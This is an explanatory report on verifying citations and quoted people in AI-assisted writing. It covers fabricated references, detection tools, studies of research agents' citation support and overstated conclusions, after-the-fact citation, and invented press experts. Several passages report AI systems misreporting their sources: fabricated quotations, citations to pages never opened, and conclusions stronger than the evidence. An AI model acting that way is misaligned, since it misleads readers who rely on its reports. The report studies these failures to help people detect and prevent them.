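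Citations still need to be looked up after an AI tool has tried to repair its own errors in them. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course.

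Neither Charlotin's list nor Press Gazette's can give a rate, but courts may catch a larger share of invented references than journals do, because a lawyer gains by exposing an opponent's false citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites amended court rules that require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

Government reports have no opposing side to check them. Zhao and colleagues point to the Trump administration's report on children's health. The journal *Science* reported that officials played down the report's fake citations. Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in government and legal documents than in research papers, because government and law have no comparable index to check against. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

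### The check, in four steps

An agent can run the following check before delivering a text. Software should do the lookups and copy in any corrections from the publisher's record.

1. Resolve the address. If the page loads, go on to the next step, since some sites return an ordinary page for any address. If the server returns a 404, look for an archived copy and cite that. If there is no copy and the run's log doesn't show that the agent opened the page, treat the address as invented. A block or a timeout proves nothing either way.
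2. Look up the identifier. A DOI or PubMed number should lead to the work named in the reference. Many invented references carry a genuine identifier that belongs to something else.
3. Compare the title and authors with the record, then the year and journal. Check every author listed, because models so often get only the first one right. If the reference has no identifier, search for the title in more than one index.
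4. Open the work, and confirm that it is the one described.

A similarity score is more useful in the third step than for quotations, because a misprint in a title rarely changes which work the title refers to. Topaz's and Sakai's teams both accepted titles that scored 0.9 or more as possible matches. But the hypothetical titles "Sleep and memory in teenagers, part 1" and "Sleep and memory in teenagers, part 2" differ in one character out of 37 and score 0.97, so the other details have to match as well.

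Indexes sometimes list works that don't exist, but people tend to skip the fourth step because an entry looks like proof. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL's 2024 conference, that other papers cite. Google Scholar builds some entries from the reference lists of other papers, so an invented work can get an entry once somebody has cited it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024.

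A journal editor has to allow for real works that are hard to find, such as old books or local reports, but an agent can treat any work it can't open as unread and either use the "cited in" form or leave the work out.

### What detection tools miss, and when they accuse wrongly

Several free tools automate the first three steps for a whole reference list. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from works they could not verify to wrong authors or DOIs.

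| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The most sensitive tools flagged about half of the good references. That would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where nearly all references are real. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, 39 of every 10,000 references are invented. If RefChecker checked 10,000 references at that rate and made errors as often as in this test, it would catch about 38 of the 39 and wrongly flag about 5,050 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

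Three documents are a small sample, and the comparison puts some of the tools at a disadvantage. HalRef expects papers in ACL's format, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, all centred on computing and neighbouring fields. Even so, Sakai and colleagues had similar trouble with their own method. It flagged 2,950 papers, and they could confirm an invented reference in only 295. The number of flags in a paper was a good guide, however, as they confirmed about 5% of the papers with a single flag but 77% of those with four or more.

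Most false accusations have ordinary causes. Software misreads a reference that runs across two pages of a PDF, or the database doesn't cover the work. The publisher's data may also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the error was in the publisher's data file.

The tools' misses are harder to see, so a clean result doesn't guarantee that a citation is sound. A tool that compares only titles will pass a real title with invented authors, and one that relies on Google Scholar may pass an invented work that has an entry there. None of the tools can detect when a real, correctly described work doesn't support the claim, which needs a different kind of check. A flag is a reason for a person to look at the citation.

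### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced an arXiv penalty for submissions containing "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". With such evidence, he said, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples, quoted by 404 Media, included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from a chatbot. arXiv would ban the authors for a year, and after that it would take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, pointed out that Dietterich had posted this on X and not on a formal arXiv page.

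The terms sounded a little softer by July, when Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. They will have to submit peer-reviewed work first only "in a number of cases," and the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

Anna Abalkina, who campaigns for research integrity, welcomed arXiv's ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). She said that research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them, and that the measure is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Richardson said that thousands of papers a year would qualify, and that staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals.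 If they punished only a few, authors would have little reason to worry.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, which supports Richardson. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but if the algorithm resembles the public tools, a person has to check everything it flags.

Others think the penalty is too harsh. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared the offence to a speeding ticket. Sakai and colleagues had already argued against automatic penalties, because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar without using AI at all. It's fair to say that a false reference doesn't prove AI use, but the author still cited a paper without opening it. Dietterich's claim that nothing in such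 a paper can be trusted goes too far, because one bad reference among 50 is good evidence of a careless bibliography but much weaker evidence about the experiments.

A co-author who ran the statistics may never have touched the reference list, but arXiv typically holds all authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson says arXiv treats adding someone's name without their knowledge as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the person's institution. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv will not suspend everyone. It will leave the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted the paper, though it may also suspend that person.

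The ban has not reduced the number of submissions. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and that in October it limited each researcher to two a month. It received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

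## Checking that a source supports the claim

A cited work may not contain the claim even if it exists, matches its reference in every detail and covers the right subject. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted such errors in a test report. One sentence in the report describes the Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, as a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the textbook covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

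Software can look up a source's address or title, but no index lists the claims each page supports. Someone has to read the page with the claim in mind and notice any part of the claim that it doesn't support.

An agent can cite only real papers and still misreport their contents. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had seven research agents find papers on calcium binding and extract the measurements. Five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cited no invented papers, but only 37% of the details GPT-5.5 extracted and 40% of those Opus 4.8 extracted were correct. Paywalls may explain some of the errors, since 37% of the real papers the agents cited were not publicly accessible.

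### Working links to relevant pages

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and gave every citation their three scores, with a judge model scoring topic and support. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
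| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, more than 94% of the cited links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. Newer models were not reliably better. Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report.

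In the last column, a citation failed if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention the fact, or left the judge uncertain, so GPT-5.4's 47.7% does not mean that half of what it wrote was false. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to every uncited sentence before it. Models often use one citation for a whole passage, but some of the uncited sentences may have been the agent's own remarks.

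The results also depend on how much of each page the judge read. For the topic test, Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't say whether they did the same for the fact test. If they did, any fact past the cutoff counted as missing, and the true support rates are higher than these.

Studies using other methods have also found that many statements lack adequate support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with search results, on medical questions. It concluded that the cited pages did not adequately support around half of the statements with citations, although its judging program was stricter than human coders. An earlier medical study by Wu and colleagues, summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o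 made with web search lacked support.

### Does more searching make it worse?

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of citations whose pages supported the cited facts.

| Limit on tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
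| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues put the average fall at 42%, meaning 42 percentage points, and attribute it to information overload. A model with notes from a hundred pages has more chances to cite the wrong page for a fact.

That is plausible, and Opus 4.6's fairly steady decline fits it. GPT-5.4's results fit less well, because nearly all of its decline comes in two drops, from 2 calls to 10 and from 100 to 150, and it loses only nine points between 10 and 100. Onweller and colleagues don't give the sample size for each limit, and a report based on two tool calls may contain only a handful of citations, so the 79% could be partly luck. A longer run may also produce a longer report with more obscure claims, which would lower the score even if the model were no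 more confused.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found no such pattern in how far reports overstate their evidence. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within any one system the number of documents was almost unrelated to overstatement (a correlation of 0.03). They measured a different fault and counted documents instead of tool calls, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does make it doubtful that a large number of sources is harmful in itself. Results from two models aren't enough reason for a developer to cap an agent at two searches.

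### Newer models and overstated conclusions

Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer systems than Onweller's team, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They examined each report's main conclusions, which usually draw on several sources. One agent searched all the documents the report cited for evidence supporting a conclusion, and a second searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. The researchers regard a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

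On one set of 65 research questions, 27% of Sol's conclusions and 29% of Luna's scored 3 or more. The share was about half for Opus 5.5, 60% for Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 5 were rare. One went to a conclusion in a report on federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. The conclusion was that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the technique can reduce both problems but not eliminate either.

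Checking each citation separately could easily miss the wrong verb in a sentence like that, because each paper does report some benefit. Other conclusions were wrong in how they combined findings. One report said that combining three methods of making a model cheaper to run would give the benefits of all three, although nobody had tested them together.

These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time when the judge gave a conclusion a score of 3 or more. But one likely cause of the problem is visible in the logs. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two-thirds of the reports, neither model opened any cited page. When Luna didn't open a page, it worked from a search snippet, typically of about 585 characters, which can miss an author's caveats because they are seldom in the first few lines.

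To test this, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write the reports again under different conditions. In some runs the models received the full text of the documents they had cited, with web search turned off. In some they were told to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
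| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to be careful can do little if it hasn't seen the caveats, and a model that has seen them may still omit them unless told not to. Reports written with both the caveats and the instruction contained nearly as many conclusions as the originals, so the models had not simply stopped drawing conclusions.

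### Exact quotations that cover part of a claim

In their clinical test, Zhang and colleagues gave the models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes with each question, so the models didn't have to search for sources or open pages. They then counted how many of each model's claims passed each stage of checking. The figures below are percentages of all the claims that model made.

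| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
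| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Many claims from the two small models at the bottom fail the early checks because the models leave out citations or misquote. Hardly any claims from the other models fail until the judge checks whether the quotations cover the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 had an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims but full support for only 37.1%. Of the 645 claims with an exact quotation, 399 had partial support and only two had none.

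Partial support usually means the claim contains a detail missing from the quotation. Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure). Its quotation mentions the aspirin, the dose and preeclampsia, but not the 12 weeks. Another model, glm-5.2, recommended two statins with the dose range for each and stated that they cut LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quotation names the drugs and describes the reductions as "high-intensity", but includes no numbers.

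Additions like these made up 347 of Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quotation, for instance with "must" in place of "should". Nine applied a recommendation to too many people, and five presented an association as a cause. These last three kinds are rarer but more worrying, because an added detail may well appear elsewhere in the guideline, while an inflated "must" probably doesn't.

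Part of the gap between models comes from the length of their claims. About half of Opus 5's cited claims were at least 35 words long, and a longer claim gives a quotation more to support. But even among claims under 25 words, 59% of Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 81% of gpt-5.4's.

The instructions also contributed. They called for an answer of two or three short sentences, which may have encouraged models to pack several points into each one, and for a "SHORT" quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quotation that supported every point, Opus 5's full support rose to 54.0% and gpt-5.4's to 88.2%. Opus 5's score also varied across three runs of the original test, from the 37.1% reported above to 43.2% and 43.4%. Its score therefore depends on the instructions and the run, though it stayed well behind the leaders in every version.

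For claims that failed only because of an added detail, Zhang and colleagues had a judge model search the guideline sections for a passage that supplied it. The judge found one for 316 of Opus 5's claims. Added to the 244 that already had full support, that gives

(244 + 316) / 658 = 85.1%.

So Opus 5 had mostly written what the guidelines state but quoted too little of them. The 85.1% is probably a little too high, because the model that found each new passage also judged whether it was enough, and a model told to look for support may accept a passage that only nearly supports the claim. A program did confirm that each new passage was in the guideline.

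A claim can be wrong even if its source fully supports it. If a guideline is out of date, for example, a sentence that reports it accurately will be wrong too.

### Citations added after the writing

Looking for a better passage after writing a claim is a form of after-the-fact citation. It did little harm in Zhang and colleagues' test because the model already had the guideline sections when it wrote. It is riskier when a model writes from memory and then looks for a page that supports the claim.

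*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. In the paper's example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. It may have taken the answer from a document it retrieved, or it may have already known the answer and cited the document because it agrees. The citation looks the same in both cases. If a system adds its citations after the text is finished, none of them can be faithful in this sense.

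Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be led to cite a different passage. A small model answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from one of its sentences, added them to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about the actor. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

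Some citations might move for other reasons, so the effect of the added words is

effect = P(cites the passage with the words added) − P(cites it without them).

This came to 9%, 14% and 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. The subtraction matters a good deal. In another version of the test, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but in every case it had already cited the same passage for something else. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they did not use a control of this kind.

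Khan and Bhuyan point out a weakness in their own test. Once they had added the words, the cartoon summary did contain the claim, so a model told to cite the passages was arguably following its instructions. They also used a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also summarises work by Van Dort and Heuss, who examined the inside of a model and reached a compatible conclusion. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

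*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in chatbot answers with the pages the chatbots had found. Depending on the product, 30% to 46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Another 14% to 53% were supported only by pages the chatbot had found but never cited, and 15% to 20% weren't supported by anything it had found. A claim may not have come from the uncited page that contains it, but for products near the 53% figure, many publishers probably aren't getting credit they should.

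If the passage confirms the whole claim, a reader can check the claim whether the agent found the source before or after writing it. But an agent that has already written its sentence will search for pages that agree with it, and on most subjects it can find one. It has no particular reason to come across the study that disagrees. Adding a citation afterwards is therefore a reasonable way to repair a claim based on something the agent has read, but a poor way to do research.

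### How often people get this wrong

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) opens with an old warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, that reference numbers may be no more than "the trappings of credibility". The paper is one of several that tried to measure how often medical authors misreport the works they cite.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) is the largest study of how often medical papers misreport the sources they cite. In this field, a "quotation" is any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it uses the source's words. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering 32,074 such claims and estimate that 16.9% were wrong. About half of those, 8.0% of the total, were major errors, which usually means that the source does not support the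 claim at all. For example, one author made a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. An example of a minor error is reporting 42 abscesses in 40 patients as "42 patients". The error rate has not improved in about forty years.

The gap between this 17% and the 52% of GPT-5.4's citations that failed Onweller and colleagues' fact test doesn't show that the model is three times as careless, because both the checks and the texts differed. The people who checked the journal articles compared each claim with the cited work, while Zhang and colleagues' judge received only a short quotation. Onweller and colleagues failed a citation whenever their judge was uncertain. Many of the journal studies counted citing a review for someone else's finding as an error, which neither AI test covered. Most of the journal articles had been through peer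 review and editing, while the agents' reports were first drafts.

The human error rate also depends on the counting method. Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put it at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. Some of those studies reported how many references they had checked but not how often the citing articles used each one. In the new review, Baethge and Jergas applied an average of 1.56 uses per reference to those studies, which lowered the error rate for the same 28 studies to 17.0%.

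A fair comparison would give people and models the same task and the same checker. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee that comes closer to this. Across about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise beyond the source. Those models are old now, and a summary is not a research report, but the result is consistent with what Singha Roy and colleagues found in newer systems.

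### Matching each part of a claim to a passage

Most of the failures above come from treating a sentence as a single claim when it contains four or five. The aspirin sentence is a good one to practise on:

| Part of the claim | In the quotation? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The advice applies to this patient | No; the quotation starts at "should be counseled" and leaves out who | Quote from the start of the sentence |
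| She should hear about low-dose aspirin | Yes | Keep |
| The dose is 81 mg a day | Yes | Keep |
| She should start from 12 weeks | No | Search the guideline |
| The purpose is to reduce the risk of preeclampsia | Yes | Keep |

An agent can do the same for every cited sentence, starting with those that contain numbers or that the conclusion depends on.

1. Split the sentence into parts that could be true or false separately. Numbers, dates, conditions and the group of people concerned are all separate parts. So is a "because" or a "therefore", since two well-supported facts don't establish that one caused the other.
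2. Open the source and find a passage for each part. A search snippet won't do, and Baethge and Jergas advise authors not to rely on the abstract either. If the agent worked from notes, it should go back to the page, because a note may already contain an error from an earlier hand-off.
3. Compare the strength of the wording. Check whether "may" has become "does", "some patients" has become "patients", or a correlation has become a cause. Then search the same source for anything that limits the claim, as Singha Roy and colleagues' second agent did.
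4. Deal with each part that has no passage. If the source supports something weaker, narrow the claim to that, so that a technique "can reduce" a problem instead of resolving it. If another source the agent has read supplies the missing part, add it. If the agent has to search for a new source, it should look for evidence on both sides and report any disagreement. If none of this works, drop the part, and drop the whole sentence if nothing useful remains.
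5. Put each citation directly after the part it supports, not at the end of the paragraph, and check the revised sentence again.

The model that wrote the sentence shouldn't be the only one to check it. A second model that sees only the claim and the passages is in much the same position as the reader. It doesn't need to be an expensive model, since Leung and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among eight judge models on this task.

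For the aspirin sentence, the agent would look in the guideline for the starting week. If another paragraph gives 12 weeks, the agent adds that passage as a second quotation. If the guideline gives a range, the sentence should give the range. If it gives no starting time and the agent has read no other source that does, the agent should delete "started from 12 weeks' gestation" and tell the nurse that the guideline does not specify when to start.

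## Quoting only people who exist, under their own names

Someone has to check that a quoted person exists, because the checks described so far only compare one text with another, and a quotation from an invented person can pass them all. Suppose a magazine quotes a therapist who doesn't exist. The article is real, contains the quoted words, and attributes them to her. Tracing the quotation further leads only to an email from whoever made her up.

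### Invented experts

In the months before September 2026, news outlets quoted "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, more than 30 times. Vice, for example, quoted her recommendation of a wall colour to calm an anxious dog. Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that Forbes, Glamour and Tom's Guide also quoted the therapist, who does not exist.

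Whoever built the persona gave it a doctor's title, Facebook and LinkedIn pages, and a position as expert in residence at Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Its portrait was probably AI-generated. It also had a profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with people who want to be quoted.

Waugh found no trace of a practice, and every profile led back to Davincified. Nobody answered his requests for proof of identity. Qwoted removed the profile after its details turned out to be false. The headline calls Nicolaou AI-generated, but the article says only that Press Gazette could not verify that she exists.

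Press Gazette had been finding sources with false identities since early 2025. Waugh (2025), in *Virtual reality*, describes "Rebecca Leigh", a "biochemist and science educator" who offered a journalist comments on the carbon footprint of avocados. She had also advised the press on budgeting and business degrees. She stopped replying when Waugh asked for a photograph of her with a hand in front of her face, a pose that was then difficult to produce with an image generator. The essay-writing company behind her profile later admitted that the name and picture were not real, and said it guarantees its writers anonymity.

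Barbara Santini is a less certain case. Vogue, the Telegraph and the BBC had all quoted her as a psychologist, though her main online presence was on the website of a sex toy seller. Waugh could not find her on the UK's professional registers, and she said she could not take calls. In April 2025 Press Gazette declined to say whether she was real. By June it said flatly that she does not exist, in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025).

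The June article's new evidence came from a former employee of the sex toy seller. He named several other experts who he said were fictional, but he said only that Santini was never available for calls or meetings and that there "could be something unusual about her". His account supports Press Gazette's conclusion but doesn't prove it. Failing to verify someone is reason enough for an agent not to quote them, so it doesn't have to settle whether Santini exists.

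By January 2026, Waugh (2026) had listed in *Named* more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared in the British press over 1,000 times between them. Three related home-improvement companies, including MyJobQuote, had supplied more than 20 of them.

A month later, Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, looked at 250 articles found by searching five British newspapers for phrases such as "expert warns". In 24 of them, almost one in ten, the expert did not exist, was untraceable or was unnamed. Press Gazette chose these newspapers because they had published such material before, so the rate for the press as a whole could be much lower. The count also combines invented people with anonymous ones, such as an unnamed "pilot" who advised Mirror readers on when to book a flight.

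In a statement republished by Techdirt as *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, names five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site ran a story quoting a sixth, an imaginary executive director.

EFF does not establish how the site produced these names. But nobody seems to have used them to sell anything, and they resemble the experts a language model invents for a story about privacy, each with an ordinary name, a real organization and a plausible remark. A research agent could easily make this mistake without anyone intending to deceive. The next agent to read the page would then find the quotation there word for word.

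### Why people invent experts

Most of the fake experts Press Gazette identified existed to help a company's website rank higher in search results. A link from a newspaper raises a site's standing with Google. Google's ranking is also meant to favour sites whose authors have real expertise, and being quoted in the press can make a fake expert appear to have it.

Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, director of publishing at Gentoo Media, gave a conference talk in 2025 on making fake profiles. She told Waugh that a flower shop can easily find a real person to write for it, but a casino struggles, and that such sites sometimes have "no choice". Google had just told the people who rate its results to penalize sites with made-up authors, and Byrne took this as proof that author profiles affect ranking, whatever Google says. It isn't proof, since Google could object to deception for other reasons. But site owners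 who believe her still have an incentive to invent authors.

Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, told Waugh that many reporters have to quote several experts on all kinds of subjects under great time pressure, so an emailed comment is a relief. Request services supply these comments and typically charge public relations (PR) firms for the chance to answer journalists' questions. Laura Purkess of The Sun described one PR contact, with no surname or agency, who often sends three or more finished comments on virtually any subject within an hour.

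The services try to screen people. Pressflow, a newer one, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in a single surge. ResponseSource runs background checks on the organizations that sign up rather than on each expert they offer. Qwoted disabled Santini's account soon after it was created, but Nicolaou later got past its screening.

Publishers mostly act after someone else has complained. Waugh (2025) reports in *Publishers delete and amend stories based on dubious experts* that publishers removed or changed dozens of stories within days of the first investigation. Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, has since made a directory of PR agencies it trusts. That should help, but Reach says some well-established agencies have recently passed on fake quotations.

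### Invented authors

Editors have bought articles from writers who don't exist or aren't who they say they are. Tobitt reports that Wired, Business Insider and others removed work by "Margaux Blanchard" in 2025. Wired published its story in May and took it down soon afterward, when it received an odd request for payment. The others removed theirs after Press Gazette began looking into the articles. Most of the stories also named people whom Press Gazette could not trace, so the author and the sources may all have been fictional. Wired admitted that its story had skipped a proper fact-check and a senior edit, which first-time contributors should generally get. Business Insider then reviewed its other first-person essays and took down 38 in all.

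Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, commissioned an article from Victoria Goldiee and then began to doubt the pitch. He called people quoted in Goldiee's earlier work, and they said they had never spoken to the writer. When he finally reached Goldiee by phone, he suspected that every answer was a lie. Four publications, including The Guardian, took down articles by Goldiee. The interviews appear to have been invented. A real person was using the name, but may not have been the person described in the biography.

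At Brown Brothers Media, the publisher itself invented authors. Futurism found that the company had laid off dozens of writers across the sites it bought and was publishing AI-generated articles under false names. Its founder, Justin Brown, admitted that until May 2026 some bylines "did not identify real people" and some biographies listed false credentials. One article on its site Space Daily began with "Now I have all the verified sources I need," a remark left over from drafting.

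The company now signs such work "Editorial Team" and discloses its use of AI in its policies. Futurism says that fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, still appear under that byline. A team byline is an improvement for a news summary, but readers take a personal essay to be about something that happened to its author, and these essays apparently had no human author.

A false author can also cost readers money. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes four apparently invented freelancers who promoted particular cryptocurrencies in Forbes, HuffPost and elsewhere.

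### How to check a person

An agent can run most of the following checks itself before it quotes someone. Telephone calls usually need a human editor.

| Check | What a good result shows | How a fabricator can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional register | Someone of that name holds the licence | Borrow a registered person's name, or claim a job that has no register |
| Employer's own page | The employer vouches for the person | Put the profile on the site of the company that wants the publicity |
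| Contact route found independently | The named person confirms the words | Hard to fake if the number comes from a register or an independent employer |
| Traceable history | Other people recorded the work before the press began quoting it | Create LinkedIn pages and blog posts; old records are much harder to fake |

Where a professional register exists, checking it is the quickest way to test whether an expert is real. In 2023 Byline Times looked for Charlotte Cremers, supposedly a London doctor, on the medical register and didn't find her. The former employee later told Waugh that Cremers was one of the invented experts. But many experts work in jobs with no register, and anyone can call themselves a "science educator".

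An employer's page is good evidence that a person exists only if the employer is trustworthy. Checking EFF's website would have exposed all six of its invented staff members. But the false information about Nicolaou led back to Davincified's own page. EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes how the publisher of Elle in Belgium put made-up journalists on its own sites. Reporters from the broadcaster VRT found the journalists' photographs in a database of AI-generated faces, and an archived page showed one of the faces under a different name.

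An expert's contact details should never come from the pitch. George Driscoll, a PR manager, found that the WhatsApp photograph for a pastry chef's supplied number showed a man who did search marketing for her recipe blog, but a more careful fabricator would have chosen another picture. Some agencies now ask the expert to email them directly, but a fabricator can also open an email account in an invented expert's name. Even a conversation proves only that someone is there, not that they are who they claim to be. The Telegraph withdrew an interview with a man who posed as a rich banker struggling with school fees.

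One way to check someone's claimed work history is to see whether a customer could hire them. Press Gazette's *Dubious experts deployed by MyJobQuote published more than 600 times* describes a gardener with a claimed 25-year career, no trace of any work, and no way to book her. Earlier press quotations should not count as evidence. Nicolaou's seemed to show an established reputation, but they all came from one source, as the lichen papers did. A LinkedIn page is also weak evidence, since Byrne says the best fake profiles are almost undetectable.

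AI detectors can't show whether a person exists. Pangram, a detector Press Gazette often uses, rated a newspaper column by the well-known investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-written. Real people use AI to write, and some probably use it for their portraits too.

The checks will also fail some honest people. A retired engineer, or a therapist with a small practice who avoids social media, may leave hardly any trace online. Press Gazette removed a dating website's spokeswoman from its list of questionable experts. A newspaper had illustrated her comments with a picture that porn performers also used. The company replied that it had not supplied the picture and that she had 14 years' experience in the business.

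An agent that can't verify someone should leave out the quotation without calling the person fake. This often loses little, because a study is a better source for a fact about sunlight and sleep than a therapist's email. If the agent needs a person's own experience, such as a flood victim's, it can rely on an outlet whose reporter met the person, and name that outlet. But an agent that quotes only people with a large online presence will keep quoting the same few, so an editor should be able to approve someone after a phone call.

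### Real names used without permission

In September 2026, Kaitlin Durbin, who covers government for The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, found that its website, Cleveland.com, had published a story under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor read it. The site said it had added her byline in error, and changed it to "Cleveland.com Express Desk", which uses AI tools and has staff review the results. Tobitt, who reported the incident, doesn't say whether AI wrote the story or how the error happened, but a system that fills in bylines automatically could repeat the mistake many times.

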